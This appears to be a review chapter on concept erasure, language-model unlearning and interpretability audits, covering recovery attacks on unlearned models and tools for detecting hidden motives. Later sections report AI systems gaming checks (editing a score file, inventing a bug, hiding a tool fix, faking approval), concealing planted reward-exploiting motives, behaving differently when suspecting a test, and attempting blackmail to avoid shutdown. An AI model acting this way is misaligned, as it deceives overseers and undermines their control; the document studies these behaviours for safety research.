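Comparing the edited model with one that never learned the concept would separate the two explanations. Researchers would train one model on a full set of pictures and another on the same set without churches, erase churches from the first, and run the same recovery test on both. Suppose an embedding restores churches in 70% of the edited model's pictures. If it also produces them in 65% of the other model's pictures, the embedding supplied nearly all the information needed to draw them. If it produces them in 5%, most of that information was still in the edited model.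 The studies use the original model for comparison, but it cannot serve as this control because it learned the concept. Training the extra model would be expensive for a large model but feasible for a small one.

A failed recovery also needs a control. STEREO's low score with a learned embedding could partly reflect general damage to the model, given its poor accuracy on unrelated concepts. Learning embeddings for concepts that weren't erased would show whether the edited model can still use learned embeddings normally.

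Two of the existing tests avoid most of the problem because they give the model almost no new information about the concept. Four photographs of a dog contain nothing about guns, so when fine-tuning on them raises ESD's rate from 2% to 24%, the model must have kept the ability to draw guns. Random noise also contains no information about the erased concepts. After ESD-u, Lu and colleagues found those concepts in 1.0% of pictures in the ordinary test, 13.0% with a standard sampler that adds some noise, and 27.7% with their stronger noise. They kept the best match from several attempts, which inflates the last figure somewhat, but selecting among pictures cannot teach the model a concept. These results are good evidence that ESD, at least, never fully removed the concept. The high rates for UCE with embeddings and inverted pictures are weaker evidence on their own, but UCE's design leaves little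 doubt that the model can still draw the concept.

An inverted picture does not always bring the concept back. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, used an inversion test without any text to recover Van Gogh's style. It succeeded in 76% of cases on the unedited model, 60% after ESD, 46% after STEREO and 0% after their own method, which also resisted six other attacks completely. VisualErase starts from pictures in Van Gogh's style and makes realistic versions of the same scenes. It then adds noise to the painting and trains the model to predict the noise that would have to be removed to arrive at the realistic version:

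target = (noisy painting − α × realistic version) / σ

where α and σ are the shares of picture and noise at that step. Suppose one number is 4 in the painting and 0 in the realistic version, the added noise is 1, α is 0.6 and σ is 0.8. The noisy value is 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2, so the target is 3.2/0.8 = 4 instead of the true noise, 1. The model learns to remove the painting's style along with the noise, and it practices this both with and without a prompt.

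VisualErase barely changed the quality of ordinary pictures, with an FID of 14.7 compared with 14.0 for the unedited model. This suggests that robust erasure may be possible with less damage to the model than STEREO causes. But STEREO's FID in the same comparison was only 15.8, even though Lu and colleagues found that it did much worse than UCE on unrelated concepts. An average over ordinary pictures can hide damage to particular concepts, including painters whose work resembles Van Gogh's.

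The 0% also has more than one explanation. VisualErase trains the model to turn noisy Van Gogh paintings into realistic scenes while leaving other pictures alone, which requires the model to distinguish the two. It may therefore still represent Van Gogh's style internally, even though none of the seven attacks could make it produce that style.

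## Unlearning in language models and attempts to recover knowledge

Unlearning means training a language model to lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. The usual targets are private information and knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Language models allow a cleaner test of whether knowledge is gone or only suppressed, because researchers can split what a model knows into separate facts.

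Unlearning differs from ROME's task of changing one fact, where the subject and the new answer are known in advance. Unlearning usually has no new answer, and it targets everything the model knows about a topic, including answers to questions nobody has thought to ask. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes unlearning from editing specific facts and from erasing attributes in a model's activations. Developers have to define the target by example, so they collect a forget set of texts about the unwanted topic and a retain set of texts about other things.

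Many studies measure unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and other fields. The questions are harmless themselves but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each has four options, so random guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

### What the methods train a model to do

One family of methods makes the unwanted text less probable. Ordinary training lowers a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Gradient difference raises that loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, by minimizing

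loss = −L_forget + α L_retain

where α sets how much the retained knowledge matters. If the probability of a token in a forget text falls from 50% to 1%, L_forget rises from 0.69 to 4.61. It has no upper limit, so the method never reaches a point where it has forgotten enough. A gentler variant, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget texts, which gives training a definite target. Another trains the model on wrong answers.

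A second family disturbs the model's activations instead of its output. The best-known method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), minimizes

loss = ‖h_new − r‖² on forget texts + α‖h_new − h_old‖² on retain texts

Here h_old and h_new are the activations at a chosen layer before and after unlearning, and r is a random vector. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, the method mostly works by flooding the residual stream with "junk" when the topic is hazardous, which makes the model incoherent. Circuit breaking is similar, but it pushes activations on forget texts to be at right angles to the original ones. For example, (2, 1) could become (−1, 2), because their dot product is zero.

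Developers can also remove the texts before training, so that there is nothing to unlearn, but they must then decide in advance which knowledge to leave out.

### Teaching some facts again and testing others

The obvious test of unlearning, which is to fine-tune the model on the forgotten facts and see how quickly it gets them right, has two problems. The fine-tuning itself teaches the facts, and without a baseline, researchers can't tell how quickly the model would have to improve to show that it had kept the knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test that avoids both problems.

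They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose the true year had been 1949, and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning really removed the fact, the weights afterward should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and Y the answer. The equation means that someone who could inspect the final weights would be no better at guessing the answer.

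Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in three steps:

1. They collect facts that cannot be inferred from one another, and unlearn all of them.
2. They split the facts at random and teach the model four-fifths of them again.
3. They test the model on the remaining fifth.

Learning the dates of other events doesn't teach a model the year the WHO was founded. If the model gets that year right after being retrained on those other dates, the answer must have been in its weights all along. The retraining presumably reverses a general suppression of facts of this kind, which also restores the facts that weren't retaught.

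The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its original training: the years of 20th-century events, school and professional subjects grouped so that they shared little, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones taken out. Each set supplied 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the test. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, since a model that has lost a fact should have lost it in every format. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on other material. Their measure is

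recovery rate = (accuracy of unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of original model after retraining)

Both models get the same retraining, so practice with the question format cannot explain a high rate. For facts from the original training, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods.

The rate slightly overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored 53% after retraining, which would still be about 79% of the way from guessing to the original score. Weak unlearning does not explain the recovery. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the event years until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years.

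The exception was a set of random birth years for invented people, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was high again, but the rates for the other two methods stayed below 35%. Even if the original model had answered every question correctly, this means that fewer than 35% of answers were right after the recovery attempt, not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially and is therefore easier to reverse. They tested only one such dataset, but the result suggests that unlearning methods look better than they are on benchmarks that teach a model fictional facts and then remove them.

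The researchers also used the birth years to check the central assumption that the facts were independent of each other. A model that had never learned the birth years was retrained on some people's and reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the others', so the facts were close to independent. In another check, the researchers stored birth years in the first half of the layers, froze that half, and unlearned some of the years by changing only the second half, so the information had to still be in the model. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forgotten years to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

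A low recovery rate would be harder to interpret. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The test also needs facts that do not overlap, so it cannot be used for skills such as programming. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require removing knowledge if developers can make it hard enough to reach, but they object that resistance to attack is difficult to measure and easy to overestimate.

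Standard tests can suggest that a model has forgotten something it can still recall. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which changed questions and strategic prompts sometimes recovered the supposedly forgotten knowledge. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3% of tests, a maximum that gives little indication of the typical rate. Prompting does not alter a model's weights, so unless the prompt gives the answer away, a recovered fact must still be in them.

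### What unlearning changes inside the model

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) argues that common unlearning methods create new suppressing neurons and leave the neurons that carry the knowledge intact. Later training can then disrupt the suppressing neurons and make the knowledge accessible again.

Shone and Dunlap looked for such changes in November 2026 by comparing publicly available unlearned models with their originals, neuron by neuron. The unlearned models came from various methods for removing the cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. They conclude that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". When unlearning generalizes, they liken its mechanism to a backdoor, a behavior triggered by a particular kind of input. Here, text about cybersecurity triggers a failure to answer properly.

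The most specific figures come from a press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), which describes two ways of scoring the same 1,987 questions. In the usual method, the model picks a letter from A to D, and some unlearned models scored close to 25%. In the other, researchers remove the letters and compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. Scored this way, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. This is consistent with Shone and Dunlap's use of "most", although they were referring to methods rather than models. 凤凰网 also describes a second way that models hide knowledge, in which the model seems to compute the answer partway through its layers and then suppress it near the output.

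A model might rank the right answer first without knowing it, because the right answer often looks different from the wrong ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. It also reports that models that had never seen the relevant texts did no better than chance when each answer's text was scored separately, with a correction for length. This makes a shortcut a less likely explanation for the 14 models, but the biology team had screened its questions, and the cybersecurity questions may have other giveaways. The remaining nine models did not pass this test, but they may still have had the knowledge.

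Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, hypothesize that unlearned knowledge comes back partly because existing methods leave out the embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into vectors. They propose an add-on called EMBER that edits this layer too.

### Copying the behavior into a fresh network

Existing unlearning methods may fail only because the models they produce don't behave enough like models that never learned the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model until its output probabilities on both languages almost exactly matched the oracle's, so that it behaved as if it had never been trained on Korean.

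When trained on Korean text, the bilingual model learned it far faster than the oracle did. A third model, which had started from random weights and learned only to match the oracle's outputs, was about as slow as the oracle. The results were similar for arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division. So two models can behave almost identically while only one keeps the old ability in its weights. The oracle also provides a baseline that ordinary relearning tests and most recovery tests on image models lack.

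Developers already use distillation, which trains a new network to match another's outputs, to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues therefore applied unlearning to a model first, then distilled it into a new network. The new network kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. However, the quality of the new network is limited by that of the model it copies, called the teacher. In arithmetic, unlearning with RMU left a teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills to keep, compared with 80% for MaxEnt, and distilling from the RMU teacher worked less well.

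Starting from random weights costs a great deal of computation. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, and α and β set how much of the old network remains. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2 and a noise value of 1 give 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.86. Distillation then repairs the damage, using the undamaged model as the teacher. More damage makes the model more resistant to relearning but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation, and only 0.01% of the training data needed labels.

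Those figures come from the small language and arithmetic models. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues' plausible but untested explanation is that they did too little repair, since they distilled on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of the original training data.

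Distillation also relies on the teacher's outputs being free of the unwanted knowledge. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* lists a finding that fine-tuning open models on harmless outputs from protected frontier models closed up to 71% of the gap in harmful capability. Those teachers had safeguards and had not necessarily unlearned anything, but the result suggests that harmless-looking text can still pass on harmful capability.

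### Leaving the texts out

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering on a larger scale, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. More than 90% of documents pass this step, which takes almost no computation. A small classifier then determines which of the flagged documents to drop. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skips the classifier and drops every flagged document, which removes 8.42% of the main training data.

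The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, circuit breaking lowered scores somewhat more than filtering did. But circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the models further, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles, much as training on photographs of a dog had made an edited image model generate guns again. The filtered models did not change under the same training. They also withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the biology the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards withstood.

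This last test measures something different from Deeb and Roger's because its training text contains the missing knowledge. Filtering makes learning that knowledge slow and compute-intensive, but a filtered model would presumably still learn it eventually.

The main weakness of filtering training data is that a model can still use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses worked against retraining the model and supplying the passage together. They also added documents with false biology to the training data, hoping to do more than keep the models ignorant. This brought no clear benefit, and fine-tuning on those documents often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly by making them better at guessing.

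Filtering with a keyword list also discards legitimate science along with the dangerous kind, and a developer who finds a gap after training has to start again. The January 2026 highlights report later work in which filtering individual tokens improved on filtering whole documents. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can even benefit from the model's ability to use supplied text, because it could give a database of sensitive biology only to vetted researchers. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't control what goes into the prompt. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research with AE Studio that also aims to restrict such knowledge while letting trusted users keep access.

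## Planted answers and audits of production models

Lee and colleagues could tell that their bilingual model still held Korean in its weights because they had also trained a model that had never seen any. Most studies of model internals have no such comparison. A researcher may report the direction for "tree", but nobody has a list of the directions the model actually learned in training to check it against. Researchers can only test whether predictions based on the claim hold, and a false claim can pass that test, as the spurious carry variable in Llama showed.

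One way around this is to set up tests where part of the answer is known in advance. Researchers can choose facts for which they know exactly what a correct intervention should change, build the training data themselves, or train a model to misbehave and test whether a method detects the misbehavior.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark of the first sort, tests whether a method can find one attribute of an entity in a language model's activations and change it without changing the others. Suppose a method identifies the part of the activation that represents a city's country. Copying that part from Tokyo's activation into Paris's should make the model output Japan as Paris's country but still output French as its language.

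Requiring both results prevents a method from succeeding by copying the whole activation. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) for Paris and (3, 5) for Tokyo, where the first number determines the country and the second the language. Copying only Tokyo's first number into Paris's activation gives (3, 1), which changes the country alone. Copying both numbers gives (3, 5), which would pass a test of the country alone but also changes the language to Japanese.

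The benchmark compares five families of methods on the language model Llama 2 7B. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions to swap, scored highest among the methods once its training also rewarded leaving other attributes unchanged. The same change improved differential binary masking, a method that learns which individual numbers to swap. Some of this success is expected, because the improved methods are trained to do what the benchmark measures. Some attributes were also more entangled than others, and the attributes became easier to separate in later layers.

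Whether the other attributes *should* stay the same is debatable. RippleEdits counts an edit as a failure if connected facts don't change too, and Gurnee and colleagues counted it as a success when swapping France for China also changed the language and the currency. A method that does well on *RAVEL* has separated the attributes, which is useful for finding them, but an editor that separated them this cleanly would leave the model with inconsistent facts about Paris.

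*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, more broadly compares methods for locating components and variables in language models. Its results support attribution methods, which use the model's gradients to estimate how much each component matters, much as Arora and colleagues did to choose neurons. The results are also evidence against using sparse autoencoders to find variables that researchers already know a model needs. This agrees with AxBench, but it provides little evidence about finding concepts that nobody has thought to label.

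Knowing the right output is still less informative than knowing the right representation, because even the spurious carry variable would score nearly full marks on a benchmark that tests only swaps.

### Concepts that prompts cannot yet produce

Researchers know more when they make the whole training set. Park, Okawa and Lee (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained image generators on synthetic pictures that vary in a few chosen properties, such as shape and color. They tracked each model during training in what they call concept space, where each axis is one of these properties. A model that draws the right shape in the wrong color is far along the shape axis but not the color axis.

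Some concepts took longer to learn than others, depending on properties of the data that the researchers call the concept signal. The model's path through concept space also made sudden turns. At these points, the model could already change a concept correctly when the researchers intervened on its internal activity, although ordinary prompts for the same change still failed.

An intervention might itself supply the missing concept, as a learned embedding may do when the concept of a church has been erased from a model. That is less likely here because the intervention started to work only at the turn. If it had supplied the whole concept, it should presumably have worked earlier in training too.

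Park and colleagues studied only toy data, but they hypothesize that generative models in general acquire abilities before prompts can elicit them. The results on concept erasure fit this hypothesis, because there too a failed prompt was poor evidence that a model lacked the concept.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

The same idea can test tools for auditing, which means investigating a model for unwanted behavior. An auditor often doesn't know what to look for, so a probe for one chosen concept is of limited use. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead had a language model describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Their method uses two further copies of the model under study:

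- The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

If h is the activation, z the description and ĥ the reconstruction made from z, training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

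where h̄ is the mean activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from the mean, and reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

This goal does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The two networks could pass information in a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both networks on written summaries, and added a penalty that kept the text readable. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse,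 so most of the information was in the words' meaning.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the summaries after reading the original text, with instructions to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer therefore starts out imitating plausible guesses about a model's thoughts, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### Fluent inventions

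Some of the descriptions contain invented details. One description of an activation from a short poem about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another named a Korean chronicle that the text, which was about Korean historical records, never mentioned. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training.

Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

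All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can test by reading it. Reading the text can't settle whether the model suspects a trick. The verbalizer is also a complete language model, so it may infer something from an activation that the audited model never inferred. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks exposed the same weakness in powerful probes.

Editing a description offers a partial test. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description for the token at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two activations at that token made the model give odd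 numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit did not mention odd answers as the goal, so the effect is hard to explain as simply pushing the model toward a word. However, the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

A case from a production model gives better evidence, because a flaw in its training data happened to supply an answer to check against. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. In one conversation, descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible clue. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and they found such data when they searched.

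### Looking for a planted motive

The most demanding test was a game in which an auditor had to uncover a model's hidden motive. An earlier team had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. The biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes and a bias against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

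The auditor was an AI agent that could talk to the model and use tools. To win, it had to establish in its report that the model knew it was exploiting errors in how replies are scored, not just notice the chocolate in recipes. With natural language autoencoders and no access to the training data, the auditor won between 12% and 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without these autoencoders, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but no feature for the motive.

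The improvement is large, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. An agent that could search the documents from the model's early training did well without seeing the model's internals, because a search for "reward model" turned up the fictional study. The choice of layer also mattered, since autoencoders trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model revealed particular biases but never the motive behind them.

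It is also unclear where the information in the winning descriptions came from. The verbalizer never trained on the invented documents, but it began as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned from them. The researchers think that the verbalizer's training drew out this latent knowledge. An auditor can use the answer either way, but to show that the motive was in the *activation*, researchers would need a verbalizer that started from a model without the planted motive.

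Gurnee and colleagues examined a model from the same planted experiment with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation generally makes a model more likely to produce. They looked at the start of its replies to ordinary requests, such as "What is 17 times 23?", and found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words for every category of prompt. Neither word appeared in a version without the planted motive, and the older logit lens showed neither. But they knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't might well have overlooked them, since the list at the same positions also contained "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

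Their other planted model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 routine coding requests, they counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the reply. The words were common in the cheating model, even on requests that mentioned no tests to cheat on, and almost absent from a clean one.

The words were already common in an intermediate version of the model, which had been trained on documents describing how to cheat but had not yet had the reinforcement learning in which it learned to do so. They may therefore partly reflect a topic in the training documents rather than an intention to deceive. The reinforcement learning then made the words more common, and later safety training made them less common, as one would expect if they also track the cheating itself.

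### Words that appear during misconduct

The lens audits of Opus 4.6 used no planted motive. Before the model's release, testers gave it tasks in which it sometimes behaved badly, and Gurnee and colleagues read the lens at those moments.

| What the model did | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system it measured | "manipulation" while typing the false values, "realistic" while deciding to make the edit |
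| Failed to find a software bug, so inserted one and planned to report it | "panic" at the change of plan, then "fake" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one and did not mention it | "hiding" before the result came back, "secret" after |
| Had a subordinate agent approve its action and treated that as human approval | "fake" and "fraud" while writing the message, "unsafe" while acting |

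These readouts are suggestive, but "manipulation" also fairly describes what the model was visibly doing to the score file. A reader of the transcript might choose the same word without seeing the activations. The lens may be showing that the model recognizes falsified data rather than that it plans to deceive. The invented bug is more informative because "fake" appeared before the model had written any word related to deception.

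A long transcript has thousands of positions, each with many layers and a list of words at every layer, so a striking word will sometimes turn up by chance. Méloux and colleagues illustrated this problem with their dead salmon. Counting the same words while the model makes honest edits to similar files would show how often this happens. The comparison with a clean model provided this check for the planted cases, so those results are firmer than the four in the table.

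### Suspecting a test

Audits are harder when a model detects that it is being tested, because good behavior in the test is then weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Models sometimes write that they may be in a test, and natural language autoencoders suggest that they also represent this possibility without writing it down. Anthropic reports signs of this on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

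Nobody can check these percentages against what the model really believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure responded to changes that ought to affect the belief. Steering the model toward or away from the idea of a test moved the measure in the expected direction. When they rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven. These results support using the measure to compare evaluations, but not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

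Results from the Jacobian lens broadly matched those from the autoencoder method. Gurnee and colleagues scored positions by how strongly the lens favored "fictional" and "simulation" over unrelated words. A position that the autoencoder method had flagged scored higher than an unflagged one about 85% of the time. The rewritten prompts also lowered this score on all eleven evaluations.

They then tested whether the suspicion affects behavior. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the emails. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and related words, such as "scenario" and "simulation", at every position across the middle layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each,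 with and without the removal.

| | Intact model | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| States in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the runs were independent, the probability of all 13 attempts falling on one chosen side by luck would be about 1 in 10,000. The runs share six prompts, so they are not fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. After the removal, the model still refused in most runs, often on the grounds that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation, so its good behavior did not depend only on the suspicion.

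### Other explanations for the blackmail

Removing more than two dozen active directions may have done more than hide the model's suspicion. It could also have weakened the model's judgment in general, which might have led it to attempt blackmail. The coherent ethical arguments in most runs suggest that any damage was not severe, but occasional lapses could still produce a 7% blackmail rate. Gurnee and colleagues compared the altered model only with the intact one in this experiment. Removing equally active directions for unrelated words, such as "email" or "company", would show how much blackmail the disturbance causes by itself.

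The removal may work more narrowly, through the text the model writes. The intact model often opens its reasoning by calling the situation a test, then reads that sentence as it continues. After the removal, it almost never writes such a sentence. Researchers could test this explanation by deleting these sentences from the intact model's reasoning and letting it continue. If it then resorted to blackmail about as often as it does after the removal, the written remark would be holding it back, and the unwritten suspicion would matter mainly because it leads to the remark.

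The directions may also have several functions. The "fake" direction could help a model detect suspicious emails as well as staged scenarios, so removing it might make the model more credulous in general. That would still raise the rate of blackmail, but the finding would be about general credulity rather than recognizing tests.

Another experiment in the same study shows how a comparison can separate such explanations. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted its task to ask for them. The model became more honest even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "ethical" and "truth" became more prominent in the lens. They then removed the directions for these words from both the trained and the untrained model. The scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean the model is more honest.

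| Test | Untrained | Untrained, after removal | Trained | Trained, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits having invented a software bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Resists instructions to deceive a user | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, the removal undid most of the training's effect and left the untrained model unchanged, so general damage is a poor explanation. On the second test, the removal also made the untrained model more deceptive, so some of the change may be unrelated to the training. The comparison is imperfect even on the first test, because the researchers chose words that had become more active during training, which probably left less to remove from the untrained model.

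### What developers now ask of these tools

In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

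Anthropic made this change partly because reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers therefore want to monitor activations directly, during training and use.

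Compute limits which tools can do this. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on each token of a long transcript is impractical. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so it could screen many transcripts, and the autoencoder could then be run on the suspicious ones. However, the lens's readouts are noisier than necessary because, as Anthropic reported in October 2026, some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average from which the original lens is computed. A revised version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, largely discards the groups that give poor readouts, and recovers known intermediate steps more reliably.

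Gurnee and colleagues warn that a clean readout from the lens does not rule out misbehavior, because a model could carry out a well-practiced kind without using the representations that the lens reads. Similarly, Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage in Spanish after they had swapped "Spanish" for "French" in those representations. They do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring on its own.

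The other new demand is for investigations after something has gone wrong. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and they have to explain their conclusions to the public. In a real incident, no one has planted a motive to check the findings against, and there is often no clean copy of the model for comparison. Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the readout, such as the mistranslated training examples that explained the replies in Russian.
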